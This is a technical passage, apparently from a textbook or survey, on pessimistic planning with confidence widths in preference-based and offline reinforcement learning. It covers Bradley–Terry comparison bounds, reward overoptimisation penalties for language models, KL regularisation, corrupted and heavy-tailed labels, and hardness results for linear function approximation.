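In ridge regression, the corresponding sum is over φφᵀ. Here the feature differences take the place of the features, and each comparison has a weight of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 and close to zero when the judge is nearly certain. The usual analysis accounts for these weights in the confidence multiplier and defines the Gram matrix as

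Λ = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

### What 100 comparisons leave unknown

Suppose the 100 labels in the three-direction example are all comparisons between the first and second directions. Every x is then (1, −1, 0) or its negative. With λ = 1, the part of Λ for these two directions has 101 on the diagonal and −100 off it, and its inverse has 101/201 on the diagonal and 100/201 off it. The width of the first direction alone is √(101/201), or 0.71, and a million comparisons would leave it at 0.71. The width of the difference between the two directions is √(2/201), or 0.10, because the uncertainty they share cancels.

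A width of 0.10 is less reassuring with comparisons than with numeric labels. If the true rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, the judge prefers the second direction only 52.5% of the time. The estimated difference then has a standard error of about 0.2, twice the true difference. Bringing two standard errors down to 0.1 would take about 1,600 comparisons.

The learner can estimate the difference between two outcomes without comparing them directly. With one-hot features and a very small λ, the squared width of a difference equals the electrical resistance between the two outcomes in a network where each comparison is a one-ohm resistor. If the learner compares the first outcome with the second 100 times and the second with the third 100 times, the difference between the first and third has a squared width of 1/100 + 1/100, so its width is about 0.14. If no chain of comparisons connects two outcomes,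 their difference remains unknown.

### Measuring rewards against a reference

If a planner subtracts α times the ordinary width, the estimated reward in each of the first two directions falls by at least 0.7α, no matter how many comparisons there are. The planner also can no longer cut off estimates at the lowest possible reward, because the comparisons don't determine where that reward lies on the fitted scale.

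Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, therefore subtract the features v of a reference outcome before they compute the penalty. The pessimistic score becomes

(φ − v)ᵀθ̂ − α√((φ − v)ᵀΛ⁻¹(φ − v)).

With the first direction as the reference, the second has a width of 0.10 and the third, which was in none of the judge's comparisons, has a width of 1.23. The reference always scores zero, so the planner moves to the second direction only if its estimated advantage exceeds 0.10α.

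Subtracting v does not affect a planner that only maximises the fitted reward, but it makes the reference a pessimistic planner's default when evidence is weak. If the second direction were the reference, the planner would default to that instead. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, so that many outcomes are well measured relative to it.

For a whole policy, φ becomes the policy's average feature vector φ̄, as in the whole-policy penalty for fixed datasets. If φ̄* belongs to the best policy, the usual argument bounds the loss by

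2α√((φ̄* − v)ᵀΛ⁻¹(φ̄* − v)).

### The price of near-certain choices

Let D be the largest possible difference between two rewards, and let

χ = 2 + exp(D) + exp(−D).

The weight p(1 − p) is never below 1/χ. For features of length at most 1, ‖θ‖ ≤ S and pairs chosen before any answers arrive, the bound of Zhu and colleagues amounts to

α = C√(χ²(d + log(1/δ)) + λS²),

where C is a constant.

The proof compares the likelihood of θ̂ with that of the true θ. The estimate θ̂ fits the answers at least as well as θ, and any improvement comes from fitting their noise. The curvature of the log-likelihood limits how far fitting the noise can move θ̂ from θ. Since this curvature is at least 1/χ times the sum of xxᵀ, the estimation error is at most of order χ times the noise, which has the same √d size as in the error bound for numeric rewards.

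| Largest difference D | Chance that the worse outcome wins | χ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with χ². When one outcome almost always wins, further comparisons reveal very little about how much better it is. The bound assumes that every comparison is as uninformative as possible, so it is far too loose when most pairs are closely matched. The printed lemma also understates χ, because it uses half of the largest difference that the proof allows. For D = 10, this gives a χ of 150 instead of 22,000.

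Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on d, coverage and the number of comparisons, so no method can improve on these dependences by more than a constant factor. But the hard cases in their proof have small rewards, so the bound doesn't show whether the factor χ is necessary.

### An instance where the fitted reward fails

To show that pessimism matters, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions and θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The judge compares the first two actions n − 1 times and the second and third actions once. The second action is much worse than the third but still wins their single comparison with probability 0.27.

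When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first coordinate of θ̂ as large as the limit on ‖θ‖ allows. The table shows the result for n = 100, a limit of 2 and λ = 1, assuming the other 99 answers give an estimate of about 0.1 for the second coordinate. The third action is the reference.

| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Width | Score with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
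| First | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 0.71 | −0.68 |
| Second | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 0.71 | −0.76 |
| Third | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

A planner that maximizes the fitted reward chooses the first action and loses 1.0. More comparisons of the first two actions cannot correct the mistake, so the expected loss stays at about 0.27 as n grows. The published theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.1, and its proof covers n above 500. The pessimistic planner chooses the third action and loses 0.1. Once n exceeds about 900, the penalty on the fourth action falls below its advantage of 0.1, and the planner switches to it.

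The experiments use this same problem, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size. As the number of comparisons grew, the maximum likelihood estimate's error in the directions that the data cover shrank towards zero, but the policy that maximised the fitted reward did not improve. The pessimistic policy's loss went to zero. The problem was built to make plain maximisation fail, so the result confirms the theorem but gives little evidence of how often real comparison data are so uneven.

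A second experiment concerns judges who rank several answers at once. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human comparisons, split each ranking into pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that a likelihood for the whole ranking makes better use of large datasets. In simulations with three random features, the full likelihood had the smaller error for rankings of four answers, and the gap was larger for rankings of nine. However, their finite-sample error bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K² for rankings of K answers, which they attribute to a loose analysis.

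### When the judge is too consistent

Pessimism cannot correct a wrong model of how the judge chooses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, consider three actions and a judge who always prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. The Bradley–Terry model can fit such consistent choices exactly only with infinite reward differences, which the limit on ‖θ‖ rules out. If the judge compares the first two actions more than about 40 times as often as the last two, maximum likelihood uses most of the allowed norm to separate the first two, and it gives the second action a higher reward than the third even though the judge always preferred the third. The third action also has a larger width than the second, so a penalty without a reference outcome lowers its reward more and makes the ranking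 worse.

Kim and colleagues instead treat each answer as a linear constraint on the rewards, which gives the correct ranking here. They also ran 200 random simulations at each sample size, with ten states, two actions and a perfectly consistent judge. With more comparisons, the error of their method fell quickly, and that of pessimistic maximum likelihood more slowly. The Bradley–Terry model would have the advantage if the judge sometimes gave contradictory answers, since strict constraints may then have no solution and their method has to allow some slack.

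### Comparing whole trajectories

In a sequential problem, the judge usually compares two whole trajectories and prefers the one with the larger total reward. If the reward parameter is the same at every step, x is the difference between the summed features of the two trajectories, and the same analysis applies. But D is now the largest difference in total reward. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, D can reach 10, which makes χ about 22,000.

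*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2023) extends pessimism to rewards that need not be linear. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum. For each policy, it finds the smallest advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories under any of these functions, then chooses the policy for which this value is largest. If the reference is the distribution that produced the data, the chosen policy is, with high probability, at least as good on average as the data. In the linear case, the guarantee matches that of pessimistic maximum likelihood up to logarithmic factors. Finding the policy is computationally hard in general, so the paper also proposes a version that replaces the likelihood constraint with a penalty.

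The guarantee requires the data to cover the target policy's trajectories, a much stronger condition than covering its individual steps. For example, in a process with two steps and two actions, the dataset might contain only the trajectories left–right and right–left. Each action makes up half the records at each step, so the concentrability coefficient C from the section on fixed datasets is 2. But the only informative comparison is between these two trajectories. With one-hot features for each step and λ = 1, the width of the difference between left–left and left–right stays above 1 however many comparisons the judge makes.

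Zhan and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. For any C above 1 and any horizon of at least two steps, there are decision problems with per-step rewards where every algorithm's loss stays above a constant, even with unlimited comparisons. In one of their examples, the coefficient for whole trajectories reaches C^H, much like the importance-sampling weights for fixed datasets. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still assumes trajectory coverage for this reason.

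*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy's state-action pairs and on constants for how clearly the answers identify the rewards. Any such result has to exclude datasets like the one above. For instance, that example can't occur if the data policy chooses each action independently of the previous action, because all four trajectories then occur.

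When the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also keeps a set of plausible transition models and plans for the worst combination of reward and transition model. This adds a transition-error term to the bound. The term does not include the factor χ and requires coverage only of individual steps. As in PDS, unlabelled trajectories can reduce only this term.

### Where the elliptical potential lemma enters

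As with numeric rewards, the lemma becomes useful when the learner chooses its own data. The REGIME algorithm, from Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, selects all its comparisons before it asks for any answers:

1. It explores without rewards and estimates the average feature vector of every policy.
2. It picks the two policies whose feature vectors differ by the largest width, adds this difference to the Gram matrix and repeats.
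3. It runs each chosen pair of policies once and asks a judge to compare the resulting trajectories.
4. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and maximises the fitted reward, without any penalty.

Step 2 is the widest-point rule from the linear bandit section, applied to pairs of policies. REGIME uses separate reward parameters for each step, so the differences have Hd coordinates. If λ is at least the largest squared length of a difference, the lemma shows that after N pairs

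largest squared width ≤ 2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd))/N,

and this holds for the difference between any two policies.

The planner can skip pessimism because its policy has the highest fitted value, so its loss is at most the estimation error in the difference between the best policy and its own. That error is at most α times a width that the lemma bounds. With α of order χ√(Hd), the loss shrinks as χHd/√N. This argument assumes that each trajectory has exactly the average features of its policy. For real trajectories, the published count is of order H⁵χ²d²/ε² comparisons when the features and parameters at each step have length at most 1. This count depends on χ, d and ε in the same way as the one implied by the simpler argument.

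The number of states doesn't appear in this count. An earlier method by Pacchiano and co-authors collects new trajectories and answers together, so the judge must also answer questions while the learner is still estimating the transitions. For 48 states, four actions, eight features and χ = 5.1, REGIME needs about 45 times fewer comparisons than that method, if we ignore constants and powers of H.

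In a linear MDP, REGIME explores with the width as its reward, as in reward-free exploration. It then estimates each coordinate of a policy's average feature vector by treating that coordinate as a reward. For the earlier problem with d = 8, H = 10 and ε = 1, the bound for a standard class of policies is about 2.6 quadrillion episodes, and with D = 10 the bound on comparisons is about 3 quadrillion. These figures are useful only for showing how the required numbers of episodes and comparisons grow.

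Comparing single actions avoids the large χ that comes with long trajectories. Zhan and colleagues analyse a judge who compares two actions in the same state by the total reward that would follow if the learner acted optimally afterwards. D is then the most reward that one wrong action can lose. If D is 1 and whole episodes are worth up to 10, χ falls from 22,000 to 5.1. However, the judge's task is harder because they must foresee the best continuation after each action.

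Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace optimistic planning with randomised exploration, which is easier to compute. They choose trajectory pairs in batches by optimal experimental design, so judges can compare all the pairs in a batch in parallel. In their experiments, the method was competitive with learning from numeric rewards and needed few comparisons.

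### Width penalties for language models

A language model's prompt is a state and its answer is an action, so the simplest version of the problem is a linear bandit. In 2022 Gao and co-authors reported over-optimisation: as training pushed the learned reward up, the true reward first rose and then fell. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) was an early attempt to counter this with a confidence width. It uses the reward model's last layer as the feature map φ, computes uncertainty from the training comparisons, and penalises uncertain answers during policy optimisation.

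The method takes less compute than an ensemble because it runs one reward model on each answer instead of several. If the last layer has 4,096 numbers, Λ has about 17 million entries, and computing an answer's width takes about that many multiplications.

The theoretical multiplier is too large to be of much use at this size. With 100,000 comparisons, the typical width at the recorded pairs is at most √(4,096/100,000), or 0.20. Even if D is 1, χ√d is about 326, so the error bound is about 65 for a difference that cannot exceed 1, and in practice the developer has to tune the penalty. The formula also treats the last layer as fixed, although training on the comparisons usually changes it.

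*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and subtracts a reference vector, as in pessimistic maximum likelihood. But the matrix in its penalty is the feature covariance of answers from the supervised fine-tuned model, the starting point for reinforcement learning. This matrix measures how typical an answer is, which may differ from how well the comparisons determine its reward.

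If the judge compares two independent answers to the same prompt, and x is the difference between their features, the average of xxᵀ is twice the covariance of the features within a prompt. A covariance pooled over prompts also includes the variation between prompts, so a direction may look well covered because prompts differ along it, even if two answers to the same prompt never do. Using a reference answer for each prompt and building the matrix from differences within prompts would avoid this.

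Other methods estimate the uncertainty without a Gram matrix. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates it with an ensemble or by prompting a language model, and includes it in policy optimisation. Hahami and colleagues describe three earlier rules for ensembles, which use the mean prediction, the lowest prediction, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Averaging reduces noise but ignores disagreement between the models, so only the other two rules are pessimistic.

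Adding any of these penalties directly lowers the learned reward, so a lower learned reward does not show that the penalty works. A fair test has to measure true quality and compare the result with a policy kept equally close to the starting model by other means.

### Does staying close to a reference policy suffice?

Most training methods already have such a constraint. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, often the supervised fine-tuned model. For each prompt, the policy π maximises

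E_π[r̂] − τ·KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers of π, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the reward usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the penalty is spread over its tokens. Zhu and colleagues argue that such terms act as pessimism because they keep the policy within the coverage of the data.

A standard inequality makes this precise. Let e = r̂ − r be the error in the learned reward, and let E₀ be the average over answers from π₀. For every policy π,

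E_π[e] ≤ τ·KL(π‖π₀) + τ log E₀[exp(e/τ)].

The last term is the same for every policy, so the regularised objective is a lower bound on the true value, up to a constant. Maximising it is a form of pessimism that needs no feature map or Gram matrix.

The constant is small only if large overestimates are very rare under π₀. Suppose every answer has a true reward of 0, and the learned reward is also 0 except for one answer, where it is 5. Suppose also that this answer has a probability of one in a million under π₀. The best regularised policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r̂/τ) and rescales. The overestimated answer then has a probability of about 0.015% with τ = 1, but more than 99.99% with τ = 0.2. Its probability passes one half at around τ = 0.36.

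A KL penalty strong enough to suppress this answer also suppresses good ones. Suppose a second answer is equally rare and has the same learned reward, but thousands of comparisons support it. The KL penalty is 13.8τ whichever of the two answers the policy always gives, whereas a width penalty would mainly affect the first. More comparisons shrink the width, but they don't change the KL penalty unless the developer lowers τ. If the errors under π₀ are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s, the τ that minimizes the bound on the loss is proportional to s, so it halves when the errors do.

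Hahami and colleagues consider the KL penalty insufficient, because policies still move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They combine both ideas by giving each answer a distribution of possible rewards and putting a cautious summary of it into the regularised objective. One of their derivations takes the worst case over nearby distributions, again measured by KL. If departures from the original distribution carry a penalty of strength ω, the worst case is

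−ω log E[exp(−r/ω)],

which for a Gaussian reward equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2ω.

Suppose the unsupported answer has a standard deviation of 3 and the supported answer has one of 0.3. With ω = 1, their cautious rewards are 0.5 and about 4.96. Even at τ = 0.2, the policy now gives the supported answer almost every time.

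## Cases where the bounds fail

A pessimistic planner does well only if the reward error is at most α times the width, the width is small along the path of a good policy, and planning turns small errors into a small loss. Each condition can fail on its own, often with no visible change in the widths.

### Rewards that are not quite linear

Suppose the mean reward at each pair is φᵀθ + Δ, where the misfit Δ varies from pair to pair but never exceeds ε in size. Besides noise and shrinkage, the ridge estimate then has a third error, Λ⁻¹ΣᵢφᵢΔᵢ. At a pair with features φ, it changes the prediction by at most

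ε Σᵢ|φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ| ≤ ε√(n Σᵢ(φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ)²) ≤ ε√n·σ.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the sum of squares equals φᵀΛ⁻¹(Λ − λI)Λ⁻¹φ, which is at most σ². Adding the misfit at the pair itself gives the full error bound, (α + ε√n)σ + ε.

The width σ shrinks like 1/√n at best, so the extra term ε√n·σ does not vanish as n grows. In an example with a single feature and θ = 0.3, all the labels are for a pair with φ = 0.1, whose mean reward is 0.08 instead of 0.03, so the misfit ε is 0.05. The planner needs the reward at φ = 1, which is 0.3, but after a million labels with λ = 1 the estimate is 0.80. The width there is 0.01, and the usual bound with ν = 0.1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05 allows an error of only 0.014. The extra term is 0.5, which matches the actual error.

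With n labels spread well over d directions, the largest width is about √(d/n), so the extra term is about ε√d. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that a learner can always achieve this and generally cannot do much better. For any finite set of actions whose features span the space, they use the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem on experimental design to choose at most 4d log log d + 16 actions to query. Without noise, every prediction is then within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth.

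Their lower bound uses many unit feature vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. A reward of δ at one action and zero everywhere else is then within ε of a linear function, so the features give almost no hint of where the good action is. To guarantee a loss below δ, a learner may need

½ exp((d−1)ε²/(8δ²))

queries. With 4,096 features, a guarantee of 5ε can take about 390 million queries, while about 35,000 are enough for a guarantee of 183ε. The factor √d does not appear in ordinary prediction, where the test cases come from the same distribution as the data and the average squared error is of order d/n + ε². It appears here because a planner can choose the pair with the worst error.

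Optimism does not correct the problem. Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which the early rounds offer only actions with very short feature vectors, and tiny misfits reverse the sign of both estimated parameters. Later rounds offer a choice between an action with reward 0.5 and one with reward 0. By then the learner confidently estimates the better action's reward at about −0.5, so it chooses the other and loses 0.5 in every remaining round.

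Adding ε Σᵢ|φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ| to the bonus, or to a pessimistic planner's penalty, along with ε for the pair's own misfit, repairs the bound. The learner must know ε to do this, and in 2019 Lattimore and colleagues knew of no method with a similar guarantee that avoided this requirement when the available actions change between rounds. The larger penalty also does not shrink to zero with more data. For d = 8 and γ = 0.99, with average width √(d/n) along the best policy, it adds about 766ε to the bound on the planner's loss, so ε must be below 0.0013 to keep this part under 1 when values range up to 100. If the action-values are only approximately linear, the loss in Lattimore and colleagues' planning result is of order ε√d/(1−γ)², and the same target requires an ε of about 0.00004.

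### Labels kept or dropped after the fact

The self-normalised bound lets a learner base its choices on earlier rewards, but the noise in each label must have mean zero given the past and the chosen features. Dropping a label because of its own reward violates this condition.

Suppose an experiment succeeds half the time, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. A laboratory records every success but only half of the failures. The average recorded reward is then about 0.67 instead of 0.5, however many experiments the laboratory runs. With 10,000 recorded labels, the width is 0.01 and the error bound is about 0.03, but the actual error is about 0.17.

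The same effect occurs if the laboratory, as an apparent precaution, repeats each failed experiment once and keeps only the second result. The average then rises to 0.75. Keeping both results would satisfy the condition, because the decision to repeat depends only on an earlier reward.

If the laboratory has a list of all its experiments and knows the probability q(r) of recording a reward r, it can still estimate the true rewards. It replaces each recorded reward by r/q(r), enters zero for each missing one, and runs the regression on the full list. These substitutes have the right mean, but they can be as large as 1/q, where q is the smallest recording probability, so the noise scale can grow by that factor. If q is 0.1, the same accuracy may take 100 times as many labels. If some reward values are never recorded, weighting cannot correct for them.

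### Corrupted labels

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who inspects the dataset and replaces a share η of its records. The paper proves that in some linear MDPs every algorithm then loses an amount of order dHη, even with unlimited data and even if the adversary changes only rewards.

The proof uses one-hot features. Some state-action pair has at most 1/d of the labels, so an adversary who uses the whole budget on that pair can shift its average reward by dη. If another pair's reward lies halfway between the true and shifted values, the learner cannot tell which pair is better.

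In the earlier problem with 48 states and four actions, 19,200 evenly spread labels give each of the 192 state-action pairs 100 labels. Corrupting 0.5% of the dataset changes 96 labels, enough to raise one pair's average reward from 0 to 0.96, while that pair's width stays at 0.1.

If each corrupted reward changes by at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for misfits bounds the added error by √(ηn)·σ, which is 0.97 in this example, and a planner can add this amount to its penalty. Zhang and colleagues use a penalty of this form with additional factors for d and H, because corrupted next states also affect values, and they replace least squares with a robust regression method. The resulting loss includes a term of order dH²√(κη), where κ measures coverage, that more data cannot reduce. For d = 8, H = 10 and κ = 1, this term exceeds the maximum return of 10 unless η is below about 0.016%.

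An older penalty for online learning is proportional to η, while the newer one is proportional to √η. For a pair with 10,000 labels, of which 96 may be corrupt, the older penalty is 0.01 and the newer one is 0.1. In a simulation with three features and a million records, the older penalty stayed close to the largest possible error when coverage was good, but grew rapidly as one direction became rare. The newer penalty was looser under good coverage but stayed bounded under poor coverage.

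*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, 2023) closes most of the gap by weighting records according to their uncertainty, so that a corrupted record in a rare direction has less influence. In linear MDPs, corruption then adds a loss of order dζ/n, which matches the known lower bound. Here ζ is the total amount of corruption and n is the number of episodes.

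The same weighting helps learners that explore. According to *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), unweighted optimistic regression can have regret of order ω√K over K rounds when the total corruption is ω. A learner facing a total corruption of 100 over 10,000 rounds can therefore lose a constant amount of reward per round. For comparison data from several agents, the method in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) likewise needs a penalty that accounts for both corruption and missing coverage.

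All these penalties need a limit on the corruption, and Zhang and colleagues prove that any offline planner without full coverage needs one. Suppose that 10% of the labels are for one action, with average reward 1, and the rest are for another, with average reward 0.5. If the data are clean, the first action is better. But an adversary may have changed every label for the first action, whose true average reward could be 0. A planner that learns correctly from clean data must choose the first action, so it loses 0.5 if the data are corrupt in this way. An online learner could try the first action many more times. With full coverage, robust value iteration needs neither a penalty nor the value of η.

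### Noise with heavy tails

The multiplier α assumes sub-Gaussian noise, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Asset returns, advertising revenue and network delays often violate this assumption.

Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 options that are all worth 0 and have 100 labels each. The noise in a label is 100 with probability 0.0001 and about −0.01 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 1. If the noise were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, subtracting 0.45 from every average would prevent any overestimate with probability 95%. With this noise, about ten options will each have a label of about 100, which raises their averages to about 1, so they still score about 0.55 after the penalty. The smallest valid sub-Gaussian scale for this noise is about 23, and using it would raise the penalty above 10.

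Robust regression avoids such a large penalty. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the main methods. Truncation discards or clips extreme rewards. Median-of-means splits repeated trials into groups and takes the median of the group averages, so one huge label distorts only one group's average. Huber regression penalises small residuals quadratically and large ones linearly.

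| Method | Requirement beyond a moment bound on the noise | Computation in round t of n |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | A moment bound on the rewards themselves | Constant to order t |
| Median-of-means | A fixed set of actions and repeated trials | Constant to order log n |
| Huber regression on all data | None | Order t log n |
| One-pass Huber regression | None | Constant |

Wang and colleagues introduced the one-pass version, which updates the estimate using only the newest label, whereas earlier Huber methods reprocess the whole dataset in every round. Both versions assume a known bound on ‖θ‖. *Breaking the Total Variance Barrier* (2026) uses a smooth variant of the Huber loss to extend its bandit results to noise for which only the variance is bounded.

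With finite variance, robust methods keep regret over n rounds at the usual rate of d√n. If only a moment of order p between 1 and 2 is finite, regret grows like n^(1/p). For p = 1.5, the average regret per round falls like 1/n^(1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many labels, compared with 100 times as many under finite variance.

The regret's dependence on d is less settled. Wang and colleagues obtain an upper bound of d·n^(1/p) and call it optimal, citing a lower bound from 2018. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson point out in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) that the noise in that lower bound grows with d. They improve the upper bound to d^((3p−2)/(2p))·n^(1/p) by eliminating actions in phases, and prove a lower bound of d^(2(p−1)/p)·n^(1/p). For d = 64 and p = 1.5, the factors in front of n^(2/3) are 64 for the older upper bound,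 32 for the new one and 16 for the lower bound.

### A parameter larger than the assumed norm

The shrinkage part of α is √λ·S, which is correct only if ‖θ‖ ≤ S. If ‖θ‖ is large, pairs with similar features can have very different rewards. Let θ = (1, −9), and suppose all 10,000 labels are for a pair with features (1, 0) and reward 1. For another pair with features (0.9, 0.1) and reward 0, ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 0.9. Under the common assumption that S = √d, with ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.18, so the second pair's pessimistic reward is 0.72, which exceeds its true reward of 0.

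The labels cannot reveal the failure, because none of them depends on the second coordinate of θ. Setting S to the true norm of 9.06 raises the penalty to 0.95, which reduces the pessimistic reward to 0, but it also raises the penalty at the recorded pair from 0.018 to 0.094. Reducing λ to 1/S² lowers the penalty at the recorded pair to 0.014, because √λ·S is then 1 and λ otherwise affects α only through a logarithm.

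An unnecessarily large S still makes the planner too pessimistic about state-action pairs with little coverage. If a pair's features have a component of length c in directions with no data, its penalty is at least cS for any λ, so the planner rejects many pairs that are only slightly unfamiliar.

The parameter norm also affects rates for fixed datasets. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues obtains a loss that grows like d^{3/2} for clean data under the usual limit of √d on this norm. If the limit did not grow with d, the loss would grow only like d.

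### A direction with no data

In the three-direction example, suppose the third direction is worth 0.9 instead of 0.2. It has no labels, so its width stays at 1/√λ however many labels the other two receive, and its penalty is at least S. The planner eventually settles on the second direction, which is worth 0.6, and remains 0.3 below the best policy. The error bound still holds, but the guarantee relative to the best policy never improves.

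Missing a pair from the data is less serious than missing a feature direction. The concentrability coefficient C is infinite for any policy that visits an unrecorded pair. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues instead uses the relative condition number, which depends only on feature directions and is essentially the coverage factor κ from the section on choosing labels. If a policy always visits an unrecorded pair halfway between the first two directions, κ is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1, or about 5.6. If the pair is halfway between the first and third directions, κ is infinite because the data don't cover the third direction.

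Changing the penalty cannot make up for a feature direction missing from the data, because reward functions that differ greatly in that direction would produce identical datasets. The planner needs either labels in that direction or outside knowledge about its reward.

### Labelling in batches

The elliptical potential lemma assumes that each width is computed with a Gram matrix that includes all earlier points. Laboratories and annotators often work in batches, and a learner that waits for their results before updating the matrix computes every width in a batch with the same outdated matrix.

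Suppose a batch contains 64 identical points in a new direction, with λ = 1. If the learner updates the matrix after each point, the squared widths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which sum to about 4.7. Without updates, each squared width is 1 and the sum is 64, far above the lemma's bound of 8.3. A rule that picks the widest points would also do nothing to prevent such duplicates.

When the selection rule depends only on widths, the repair takes little computation. The learner can add each chosen point to the matrix immediately, which takes about d² operations per point, and collect the labels later.

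An optimistic learner needs the rewards to choose its next action, so it cannot plan a whole batch this way. It can instead end each batch when the determinant of the matrix has doubled, as in the OFUL variant that rarely recomputes its choice. The old squared width of any point is then at most twice its current squared width. In the example, this gives batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 points, and the old squared widths add up to 6.0 over the first 63 points.

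Fixed batches are harmful mainly at the start. A second batch of 64 points in the same direction adds only 0.98 to the sum, and a third adds 0.50. For λ ≥ 1, at most d log₂(1 + n/(dλ)) batches can more than double the determinant. Each of these adds at most its number of points to the sum. In every other batch, the squared widths from the start of the batch are at most twice the current ones.

When the set of actions is fixed, Lattimore and colleagues avoid adaptive choices within a phase. Their algorithm starts each phase by computing how to spread the labels over the remaining actions, collects them all, and then eliminates actions whose estimated rewards are too low. The phases double in length, so there are about log n of them. With k actions and exactly linear rewards, the regret is still of order √(dn log(nk)).

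### Accurate rewards but exponential planning errors

The guarantees for planning rely on linear transitions. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show what can happen if only the action-values are linear. They make two assumptions:

- For every policy π and step h, there is a θ such that Q_h^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ at every state-action pair.
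- All features have length at most 1, and at every step the average of φφᵀ under the data distribution has smallest eigenvalue 1/d, the largest possible value.

The planner has independent records from these distributions, with rewards between −1 and 1. For a single step, ordinary least squares would have a squared parameter error of order d/n. Over H steps, however, every algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records on some such problem, even to estimate the value of one given policy to within a constant.

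In the construction with d = 8, each step has four ordinary states and one hidden state that never appears in the data. From any ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's hidden state, and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same index. The hidden state's features are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features for the first action. Because action-values are linear in the features, the hidden state's value is half the sum of those four action-values, or twice their common value.

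The value therefore doubles at each step, and so does any error that the four estimates share. Over ten steps, the factor is 1,024. The policy is worth 1 if the mean reward in the last ordinary states is 1/1,024, and 0 if that mean is zero. Rewards there are either 1 or −1, so the planner has to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.05% of the time, which takes on the order of a million records. With 20 steps, it would take about a trillion.

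In this version only the rewards are noisy, but a variant in the paper's appendix shows that better reward labels do not solve the problem. All the variant's rewards are known exactly after a few labels: 1 in one final state, −1 in another and 0 elsewhere, which is linear in the features. The uncertainty is about which final state the process reaches, and the hidden states amplify that error in the same way. The theorem gives a bound of order (d/2−1)^(H/2), and its proof supports the larger exponent H − 2. The variant's data come from a single policy, but its action-values are linear only for the policy being evaluated.

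A reward penalty cannot help, because the reward error is already zero. Pessimism about values would be safe but could forgo reward. Suppose the planner must first choose between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem. If it cannot tell whether the hard problem has value 0 or 1, either choice could earn 0.5 less than the better one.

Linear MDPs exclude these constructions because, with linear transitions, the hidden state's next-state probabilities would equal half the sum of four probability distributions and so would add up to 2 instead of 1. PEVI's requirements therefore grow only polynomially with H, by a factor of 16 when H doubles from 10 to 20.

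Wang and colleagues also describe two weaker conditions under which policy evaluation can still work. One is policy completeness, a version of Bellman completeness for the policy being evaluated. The other is a limited shift between the data and the states that the policy reaches next. If C_h limits that shift at step h, the bound on the squared error contains the product of all the C_h. When C_h is 1.5 at each of ten steps, this product multiplies the bound by about 58. If the planner can interact with the environment, it can also run the policy from chosen state-action pairs and measure the returns directly, which avoids regressing one estimate on another.

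### Features learned from the same labels

The self-normalised bound requires each point's features to be fixed before its label is observed. This condition can fail when a neural network learns its features from the labels, because every feature vector can then depend on all the noise, including the noise in its own label.

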